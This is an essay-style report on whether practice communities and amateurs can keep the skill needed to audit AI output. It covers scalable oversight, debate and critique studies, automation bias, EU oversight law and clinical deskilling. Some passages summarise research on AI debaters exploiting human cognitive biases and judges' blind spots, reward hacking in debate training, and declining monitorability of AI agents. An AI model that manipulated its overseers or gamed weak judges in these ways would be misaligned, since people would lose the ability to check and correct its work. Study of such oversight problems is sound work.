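# Whether amateur and practice communities can keep the expertise needed to audit AI

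## What auditing AI asks of people

Auditing AI work means judging whether it is correct and fit for use, and finding its errors. Most plans for using AI safely include people doing this at some stage. For example, a programmer reads AI-written code before it goes live, a radiologist confirms an AI's reading of a scan, or a mathematician checks that a proof proves the right theorem. These people mostly learned to judge such work by doing it for a living. If AI does the work instead, the jobs that trained them may disappear, and so may the supply of auditors.

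Practice communities are one place where the skill might survive. Their members keep exercising a skill together for learning, sport, heritage or readiness, and not mainly for production. Some are amateurs, who are unpaid but can be very good. Others are professionals who train in simulators or set aside hours to work without the machine. Whether such groups could supply auditors depends on what an audit requires of the person doing it.

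### Where human judgement enters

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI on work that is too hard or too plentiful for them to check unaided. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues focused on quantity, asking how to train a model well with limited human supervision. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined the problem in terms of difficulty, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites both definitions and argues that the amount of AI output threatens to exceed what people can check long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. Its evidence comes from software, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Daniel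 Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

People start judging AI models during training. Developers show people sample answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred ones. Errors that the raters cannot see go uncorrected, and training reinforces any that make an answer look better. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to extend this kind of supervision. Process reward models score each intermediate step of a solution, which works best where every step can be checked, as in mathematics. In recursive reward modelling, developers train models to do the evaluating, in a hierarchy that ultimately depends on human judgement.

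In debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person weighs the arguments as a juror would, without doing the underlying task. Experiments are needed to find out how much the person has to know for this to work.

Reviewing finished work is more familiar. There is usually too much for people to check, so organisations use automated checkers, such as test suites, security scanners and other AI models. Somebody then has to find out whether the checkers catch what they should, and that job is easy to neglect. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as writing that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read output from Astra, OpenAI's own model.

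*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks what an overseer can achieve by how much it demands. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails. Error detection demands more, and synergy demands the most. In synergy, the overseer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, so that person and machine together can do better than either would alone. The order is debatable, since taking over a failing system can call for more skill than noticing that it has failed. But the ranking draws attention to false alarms, which talk of "catching errors" leaves out. A checker who finds every error may still be of little use if they also mark a lot of sound work as faulty.

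### Three abilities in one code review

Suppose an AI agent submits a change to an online shop's payment code that makes it retry failed charges. The change is tidy and passes every test, but sometimes the bank completes a charge and its reply gets lost, so the shop charges the customer twice.

To write this change correctly, the programmer has to know that a lost reply looks to the shop just like a failed charge, and has to attach a unique reference to each charge so that the bank can discard duplicates. Recognising the error takes less ability, or at least a different one. A reviewer who has never designed such a safeguard might still ask what happens when the reply goes missing. A reviewer with forty changes waiting also has to see, before reading any code, that this one deserves an hour, unlike the reworded help page. The clues are that it touches money and that the tests simulate only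 clean failures.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish the first two abilities as execution, producing a first version of the work, and evaluation, judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. An earlier study by one of them used this distinction to sort 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a database of occupations. That study describes what jobs involve, but does not measure how good the people in them are at execution or evaluation.

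Knowing when to look closer gets less attention than the other two abilities, though a busy reviewer uses it constantly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes its author's own site, where a machine validates the format of every AI-written change before it arrives, but this doesn't show that the change is correct. The book recommends automated monitoring that directs reviewers' limited attention to the cases that need it and leaves the decision to a named person. This is sensible, but the monitor is then another automated checker, and the reviewer never sees the cases it fails to flag. Reviewers also take two shortcuts, either of which would let the double charge through. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and that the agent will do what its stated plan says.

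The prospects of practice communities depend on how much of the ability to do a task a person needs in order to recognise when someone else has done it badly, and this varies with the task. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes checks that are limited in scope and take little effort from checks that need nearly as much competence as producing the work. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third, but finding the gap in a long proof requires much more skill. On the pessimistic view, students cannot spot an error in a derivation if they never absorbed its correct form.

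Osano does not think the usual comparison with calculators settles whether AI will erode expertise, though he accepts that similar fears about calculators were wrong. Calculators did little harm because pupils learned the foundations first and, since the tool only did arithmetic, still had to learn everything beyond it by hand. A calculator is also reliable within its range and gives no answer outside it, whereas generative AI produces plausible output at every level, even when it is wrong. Osano therefore proposes that students construct work themselves before delegating it, and delegate only what they can independently verify. He leaves open whether the first rule reflects a hard limit on human learning or just the way teachers have always taught mathematics. If it is a hard limit, a community that only reviews AI work will lose its expertise over time, so its members will have to keep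 producing work themselves.

### Automation and its human backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warned that automation can erode the skills of the people meant to back it up. It focused on process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate whatever they can, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. But skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may be a novice again by the time the alarm sounds. The operator ought to be better than average at that moment, because an alarm means that the plant needs unusual handling.

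Knowledge also fades without practice. People quickly recall only what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace this experience. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Writers today distinguish *deskilling*, in which people lose a skill because a machine now does the work, from *never-skilling*, in which they never acquire it because the machine did the work from the start.

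Watching is no easier than taking over. Even a motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but operators can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty arises if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", because the operator has no standard for checking the computer's decisions, only a general sense of whether they look acceptable.

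Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. How realistic the simulator must be depends on the skill. A primitive one can teach how a plant basically behaves, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping that people will practise without being told to.

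Two publications from 2026 apply the argument to AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an article whose views the Forum attributes to its author alone, describes competence as an asset that depreciates, and argues that better AI speeds up the depreciation because people hand over more of the work. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The lawyer may eventually stop sensing when somebody has strategically left out a clause. The author wants institutions to require "structured practice without the system", as airlines do for pilots.

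*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who approves an agent's steps all day stops reading them closely. Developers may then treat those approvals as evidence of success and train on them, and the next system learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The paper calls this loop potential. If it exists in practice, poor auditing lets errors through and also leads to systems whose errors are harder to see.

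They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say that a tired or out-of-practice reader gets less from an explanation and that a wrong explanation can mislead. Their proposals include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and seeded errors, known mistakes planted in otherwise verified work to test whether checkers find them.

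Both pieces argue from other people's data, and some of that data is limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely on a brain-recording study of people who wrote essays with a language model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study had only 54 participants and that a published critique has since challenged its methods. The paper also presents evidence on the other side. A meta-analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults linked the use of everyday technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, and classroom research found that calculators improved pupils' skills. None of this research tests whether people who review AI work keep their skills. Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible, but how strongly it operates with AI is still unknown.

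Reviewers who have kept their skills can also fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. The World Economic Forum article mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time even though the information they needed was available to check. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the research, experts show the bias too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Accountability seems to work better. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt answerable for their decisions checked more and deferred less.

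Gan and Gan distinguish between a reviewer who has lost track of the current situation, one who defers to the tool, and one who no longer has the skill. Practice mainly addresses the loss of skill. It can preserve *verification capacity*, a group's ability to detect specified errors without the automated checker it normally uses. A community with plenty of verification capacity could still audit badly if its members saw the tool's verdict first.

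### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police and border uses.

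Organisations that use high-risk systems have a matching duty under the European Commission's text of *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Neither article sets out how those people are to stay competent once the AI does the routine work, nor how anyone would test them, as Gan and Gan observe. Making people aware of the bias is also a weak remedy, because instruction has failed to cure it.

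The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) loosened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge. Organisations must now support the development of "AI literacy" among their staff but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Act's oversight duties have yet to take effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law.

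In the United States, licensed nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and they must pass an operating test every year. The AI Act has no equivalent of either rule.

### What practice can and cannot build

Putting in hours is not enough to keep a skill, let alone improve it. The psychologist Anders Ericsson studied music academies, where master teachers taught students individually and helped them set goals and methods for practising between lessons. Ericsson and Harwell recall that the term *deliberate practice* originally meant this solitary, teacher-guided work. More generally, it means training on tasks chosen to improve a particular weakness, with prompt feedback and repetition. A pianist who plays the same favourites every evening isn't doing this, nor is a programmer who skims code and never learns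 which faults they missed. A reviewer who checks code changes containing deliberately planted errors, then sees the answers, comes much closer.

How far practice explains who becomes good is a matter of dispute. In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled the studies that had measured both practice and performance. These are the shares of the differences in performance between people that practice accounted for:

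| Field | Share explained by deliberate practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | under 1% |

Deliberate practice explained about 12% of the differences in performance overall, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014). That figure predates the study's *Corrigendum* (2018). Ericsson and Harwell objected that the analysis had departed from the original meaning of deliberate practice. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald replied in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020) that Ericsson's own position was inconsistent.

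The figure for professions measures how well hours of practice predict which professionals outperform their colleagues, nearly all of whom have practised a good deal. It cannot show what would happen to a surgeon or a programmer who stopped, so it does not rule out keeping auditors skilled through practice. It does undermine any scheme that certifies auditors by counting their hours. Organisations will have to test whether auditors can find errors.

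*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) offers a reason why practice might produce reliable intuition in some fields and not in others. Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented the failures of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had long studied firefighters and others whose intuition works, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to have patterns a person can learn, and the person must have had long practice with good feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who forecast distant political events meet neither. The forecasters may feel just as sure of themselves, so Kahneman and Klein put little weight on an expert's confidence.

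The order of the fields in the table is at least consistent with this, with rule-bound games at the top and the professions at the bottom. Software review falls in between. Code follows strict rules, but a reviewer who misses the double charge may not hear about it for months, or ever. Auditing AI adds another difficulty because the patterns may change, so a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes could find that its successor makes different ones.

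### Four questions for any practice community

A claim that a community could audit AI needs good answers to four questions, and answering one well does not help with the others.

- **How much skill survives?** A community may keep the professional standard, or only the parts that are pleasant to practise. Bainbridge's operators suggest that the finer points go first.
- **Does the skill carry over to judging work the person did not do?** The test is to score people's verdicts against ground truth, the independently established right answer, and to count false alarms as well as missed errors.
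- **Are there enough people, and do new ones keep arriving?** A dozen ageing experts can preserve a craft for a while, but they cannot review the output of systems that write most of the code at the largest AI companies.
- **Is their judgement independent of the machine?** People who learned from an AI, practise against it and look up its answer before giving their own may share its blind spots. Their agreement with it would then be worth very little, however skilled they were.

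## How much expertise a judge needs when AI helps with the checking

If AI could help untrained people judge expert work, the loss of professional training would matter much less. A hobbyist who couldn't write the shop's payment code might still judge it correctly after hearing two AI systems debate it. Experiments so far give limited support for this idea. AI help makes untrained judges more accurate in some settings, mostly where it gives them something small they can check themselves.

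### How debate and critique lower the skill required

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The judge may know less than either system, but each system can attack what the other has said. Developers can train the systems on the judge's verdicts, which rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes. They assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

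In the payment example, one debater might argue that retrying failed charges is safe because every test passes. Its opponent answers that the bank may have completed a charge but its confirmation never arrived. The first debater says the bank would discard the duplicate. The opponent points out that the bank can only do this if both requests carry the same reference, and that the code never creates one. The judge now only has to look for a reference in a few lines of code, rather than assess the whole change. That takes much less skill than designing the safeguard, though the judge still has to understand why the reference matters.

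In critique, one model does the work, another lists its faults, and a person decides which faults are real without hearing an opposing argument. The person can check specific claims instead of searching the whole work, but isn't told about faults the critic missed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, and the missing reference in the payment code is also an omission.

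Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how many a reader would have to reject to find the real faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but also reported problems that did not exist. One of those studies found that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so a judge may be no better off with better AI.

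### Experiments up to 2024

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested whether non-experts could approach expert judgement when a model helped them answer questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues studied debate, which required debaters who knew more than the judge, so they let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate after debates than after *consultancy*, the control, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted.

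Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 with language models of different strengths as the experts. Judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Under consultancy, however, judges agreed with stronger models more often and were less accurate as a result, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with weak language models and widened the tasks to include mathematics, coding and logic. In many of these tasks the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and debate no longer reliably beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage also weakens in reading tasks once the judge can see the passage. Some of the early gain probably came from debaters finding the right sentence for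 the judge to read. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how well debate would help someone judge a long piece of work.

### Human judges since 2025

Newer experiments have judges assess factual claims instead of answers about reading passages. Three of them recruited judges through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies, and none required expertise in the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and compared people who held mainstream views with sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. *Human-AI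 Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

| Study | What people judged | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 claims (judges with mainstream views) | 64.2% before, 71.1% after | Consultancy: 63.4% before, 55.9% after |
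| Carro and colleagues | Claims about little-known developments | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | Consultancy: 51.3% before, 48.8% after |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini sentences that the AI checker was unsure about | No significant gain over 69.3% unaided | Quoted evidence without a verdict: 73.3% |

The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues report is less impressive than it looks. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%. They started below that, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate corrected many of these judges but left the group's score not far above 50%. Combining several judges' votes gave somewhat better results.

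Confidence was informative in this experiment, despite Kahneman and Klein's warning about it. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75% when the researchers kept only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, but this excluded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. An organisation could use the same filter, but somebody else would have to judge the rest of the work.

These results go beyond those from 2024 because debate helped human judges even when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. The consultancy figures also show how easily a single AI adviser can talk people out of a correct belief. Among judges who held mainstream views about COVID-19, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant contradicted them. This matters for practice communities because asking one chatbot about a piece of AI work is much closer to consultancy than to debate.

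It is also unclear from these experiments what an untrained judge adds. Carro and colleagues gave their questions to AI judges too, and debate helped those judges in few settings. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most other models did not change significantly. However, when the models were not instructed to hold a particular belief, all five commercial ones scored about 85% or more before reading any debate, while the human judges scored 57.6% after reading one. On questions like these, an untrained judge would be useful mainly because their mistakes differ from the AI's, or because nobody can be sure that the AI is honest.

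Jain and colleagues found that people improved on an AI checker's results when they judged only the sentences it was least confident about. The AI judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, against 75.1% for the average unaided person. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while people's majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and people cannot catch the mistakes it makes confidently. Combining people and AI without dividing the work this way is less promising. Margondai and colleagues review experiments in which the combination often did worse than the better of the two alone, though most of that evidence predates today's language models.

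### When the judge has something to check

Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, improved overall accuracy. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's own verdict was correct, and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence made people significantly less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. Presenting two opposing AI arguments avoided that problem but didn't improve overall accuracy, possibly because people ignored them.

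This help became less useful as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, average unaided accuracy was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display with verdict and confidence now reduced it. The comparison is between rounds and does not follow each person, so some of the rise could be due to weaker participants dropping out. The result is still encouraging for practice communities, because these people apparently got better at checking by practising it, without producing any of the work. However, checking a sentence against a web page is a fairly easy kind of audit, and few professional judgements can be settled that way.

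People can also be swayed by how a debater presents a case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two AI systems. When the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit common weaknesses in human judgement, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. They used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. But AI systems trained to win debates could learn similar tactics, and only 30% of participants correctly identified which side the researchers had altered.

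Participants who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive. Liu and colleagues call this an association. Better reasoners may pay more attention to physical evidence, and nobody has tested whether telling people to look for it would help. Judges were also more accurate when the truthful side spoke first. But there were only four stories, and the same side opened every debate about a given story, so two of the culprits may just have been easier to identify.

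A study of AI judges by Elasky and colleagues helps explain why some judges gain more from a critic than others. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's answers. A critic improved the verdicts in three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when there was a critic, treating its objections as testimony. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If people behave similarly, an amateur auditor needs to know how to test an objection, for example by running the input that supposedly breaks a program.

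*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes this the basis of a formal procedure. A person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of short checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one in three, a false claim has at most a one in 81 chance of passing four checks. The calculation holds only if the limit applies to every check regardless of what came before. This is hard to guarantee in conversation, because the AI's answers influence which questions the person asks next and could lead them away from the claim's weak point. Someone also has to design checks that a false claim would probably fail, and that may take an expert.

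The advantage shrinks when no single step reveals the error. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes using debate in training AI on mathematical problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Debaters learned to point out mistakes, or to exploit the judge's blind spots, much more easily than they learned to convince the judge of a correct solution over an opponent's flawed one. To recognise the correct solution, the judge may have to derive it independently, which takes nearly as much skill as solving the problem. Mathematicians can avoid some of this by having a computer check every step of a proof, but most professional work has no equivalent.

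All of this evidence comes from research settings. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

Debate and critique also depend on getting useful evidence out of the AI, and this is becoming less certain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studies *monitorability*, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute has tracked the properties that make this possible in pre-release tests of leading models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

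The finding is about catching AI agents that misbehave, not about how well people audit finished work, but it is still bad news for plans that rely on amateurs. An expert can often judge the payment code by reading it, even if the agent's account of its reasoning is useless. Someone with less expertise depends more on that account, so they probably lose more if it becomes less informative.

### Whether people can judge work they have never done

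Auditors might also learn to judge a field by spending time with the people who practise it. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, immersed himself in the community of gravitational-wave physicists from the mid-1990s, and eventually could talk physics with them as they did with each other. He could not do their calculations or contribute to their papers. Collins called this skill *interactional expertise*, fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work.

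In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans argue that this fluency involves more than vocabulary, because conversation carries much of a field's unspoken knowledge. With enough conversation, an outsider's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. The strongest version of the idea is that no test using language alone could tell the outsider from the practitioner. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They did not fully believe it themselves when they began testing it on blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing. They were surprised when they failed to find its limit.

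In 2006, Collins tested his own fluency in gravitational-wave physics. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions set by an expert, and nine researchers in the field tried to pick out the physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins, according to *Faking it for physicists* (2006). Physics World's *spot the physicist* likens the method to a Turing test, with a sociologist in place of the computer.

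The result shows that Collins could explain the subject convincingly, but not that he could find errors in a physicist's work, which nobody asked him to do. To test that, researchers could give him a mix of sound papers and papers with deliberately planted errors, then count the errors he missed and his false alarms. We also can't infer much about how many other people could reach his level from seven answers by one man who had spent years with the physicists. Sounding like an expert is a particularly weak qualification for auditing AI, since language models can also explain wrong answers fluently.

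An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish better shows what interactional expertise might contribute. Barish was the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Collins thought the team needed more basic research on noise before it could build such large machines with confidence. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already measured tiny movements with the necessary precision, and that doing the same over a longer distance was engineering. Collins understood the issue well enough to press Barish on it, but he had based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. He was in much the same position as the judge of an AI debate, who can weigh an objection once somebody else has found it.

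Collins and Evans also suggest that interactional expertise depends on regular contact with people who do the work. Without it, a person's command of the field's language would fade or become distorted. They say this idea needs testing. If it is right, a community of reviewers has a second reason, besides Osano's, to keep doing some of the work by hand.

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, are more hopeful about people who judge work they could not produce themselves. They describe a new kind of expert, the orchestrator, who directs AI systems, validates the results and takes responsibility for them. Orchestrators first become aware of what AI can do, then learn to balance their own judgement against the AI's abilities, and finally redesign ways of working around both. The paper's main example is Maya, an accountant learning to build business software with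 AI.

Their account of judgement draws on the Dreyfus Skill Model, in which learners begin with explicit rules and gradually develop intuition through experience. A new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs, while an experienced one notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register it. Rousse and Scapini think that evaluating AI output takes both this sense of when something is wrong and the ability to work out why. Other researchers dispute the model, including the psychologist Fernand Gobet, who argues that it badly underestimates how much experts rely on analysis and on searching through possibilities. Both sides agree that expertise takes long experience of the field, which someone who has never done the work would have to get in some other way.

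The paper offers cases instead of measurements, and they don't settle whether people can audit without that experience. In one, a construction manager with fifteen years in the job saw an AI-drafted reply to a coordination problem and at once objected that it didn't sound like the manager's own writing. In another, one author's eight-year-old daughter made a song with AI tools in an afternoon and, in the authors' view, learned to tell when the lyrics expressed what she wanted. She was the authority on what she wanted, but an auditor has to find errors by a standard that doesn't depend on the auditor's wishes.

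Rousse and Scapini doubt that the supply of orchestrators will last, because AI makes them necessary but may also remove the entry-level jobs and apprenticeships in which people developed the judgement the role requires. They propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which novices work with AI under human mentors who make sure they still gain experience. They describe this answer as exploratory. It also depends on a supply of mentors, and today's mentors mostly learned by doing the work themselves.

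## Doctors, programmers and accountants who lost skill to automation

Practice communities would have to guard against both deskilling, which is losing a skill by relying on a machine, and never-skilling, which is failing to acquire it. Randomised experiments show that people learn less when AI does their work for them, at least in the short run. There is less evidence that experienced professionals lose skill by using AI, and some of it conflicts.

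### Polish doctors after three months with AI

The best-known case of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

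The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the installation. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place, so that the doctors had time to get used to it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the installation and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Few studies come closer to measuring verification capacity, because the doctors were looking for a specified problem without the AI they had come to use.

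A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long each inspection took. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which may be partly chance, since more ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones.

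The examinations done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the old unaided rate, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload would have lowered both rates, although the doctors may instead have lost so much skill that even AI could not make up for it. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed.

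Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time doesn't explain the result, because the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in three months. They attribute the fall to reliance on AI, which they say makes people less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically.

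The remedy depends on whether the doctors lost skill or attention. In another letter, which shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend "deliberate AI-off practice", meaning periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled. They also suggest that doctors may be moving their effort elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI fails. However, the Polish doctors already worked without AI in almost half of their examinations after the installation. If the fall was real, this regular work without AI did not prevent it. The work probably gave them too little feedback to count as deliberate practice, because someone who overlooks an adenoma seldom finds out.

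Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that proper trials should now establish whether the effect is real.

### Later studies that found no decline

Two larger studies have not found the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure doesn't need a laboratory result, but it has been validated less thoroughly than the adenoma rate.

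The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it, and 36.3% after they stopped. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group's before and after rates were not significantly different. So AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but did not measurably change their ability to work without it.

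This is reassuring, with some reservations. The margin of error is wide enough to include a modest decline among the experienced doctors, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors were still learning their job, and the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

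Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any deskilling may therefore disappear once the AI is gone. But this does not explain the results of the other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, in which Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at a Yokohama hospital for three years. These doctors also alternated, because half of the hospital's examination rooms had AI. In a comparison of 4,712 patients, unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at it to begin with improved. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers suggest that some of this skill may have come from working with the AI, but concede that the alternation makes this hard to establish. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

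*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, rates the Polish result as a "signal", a category for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That rating seems fair. Still, in a survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

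### What a decade without practice does

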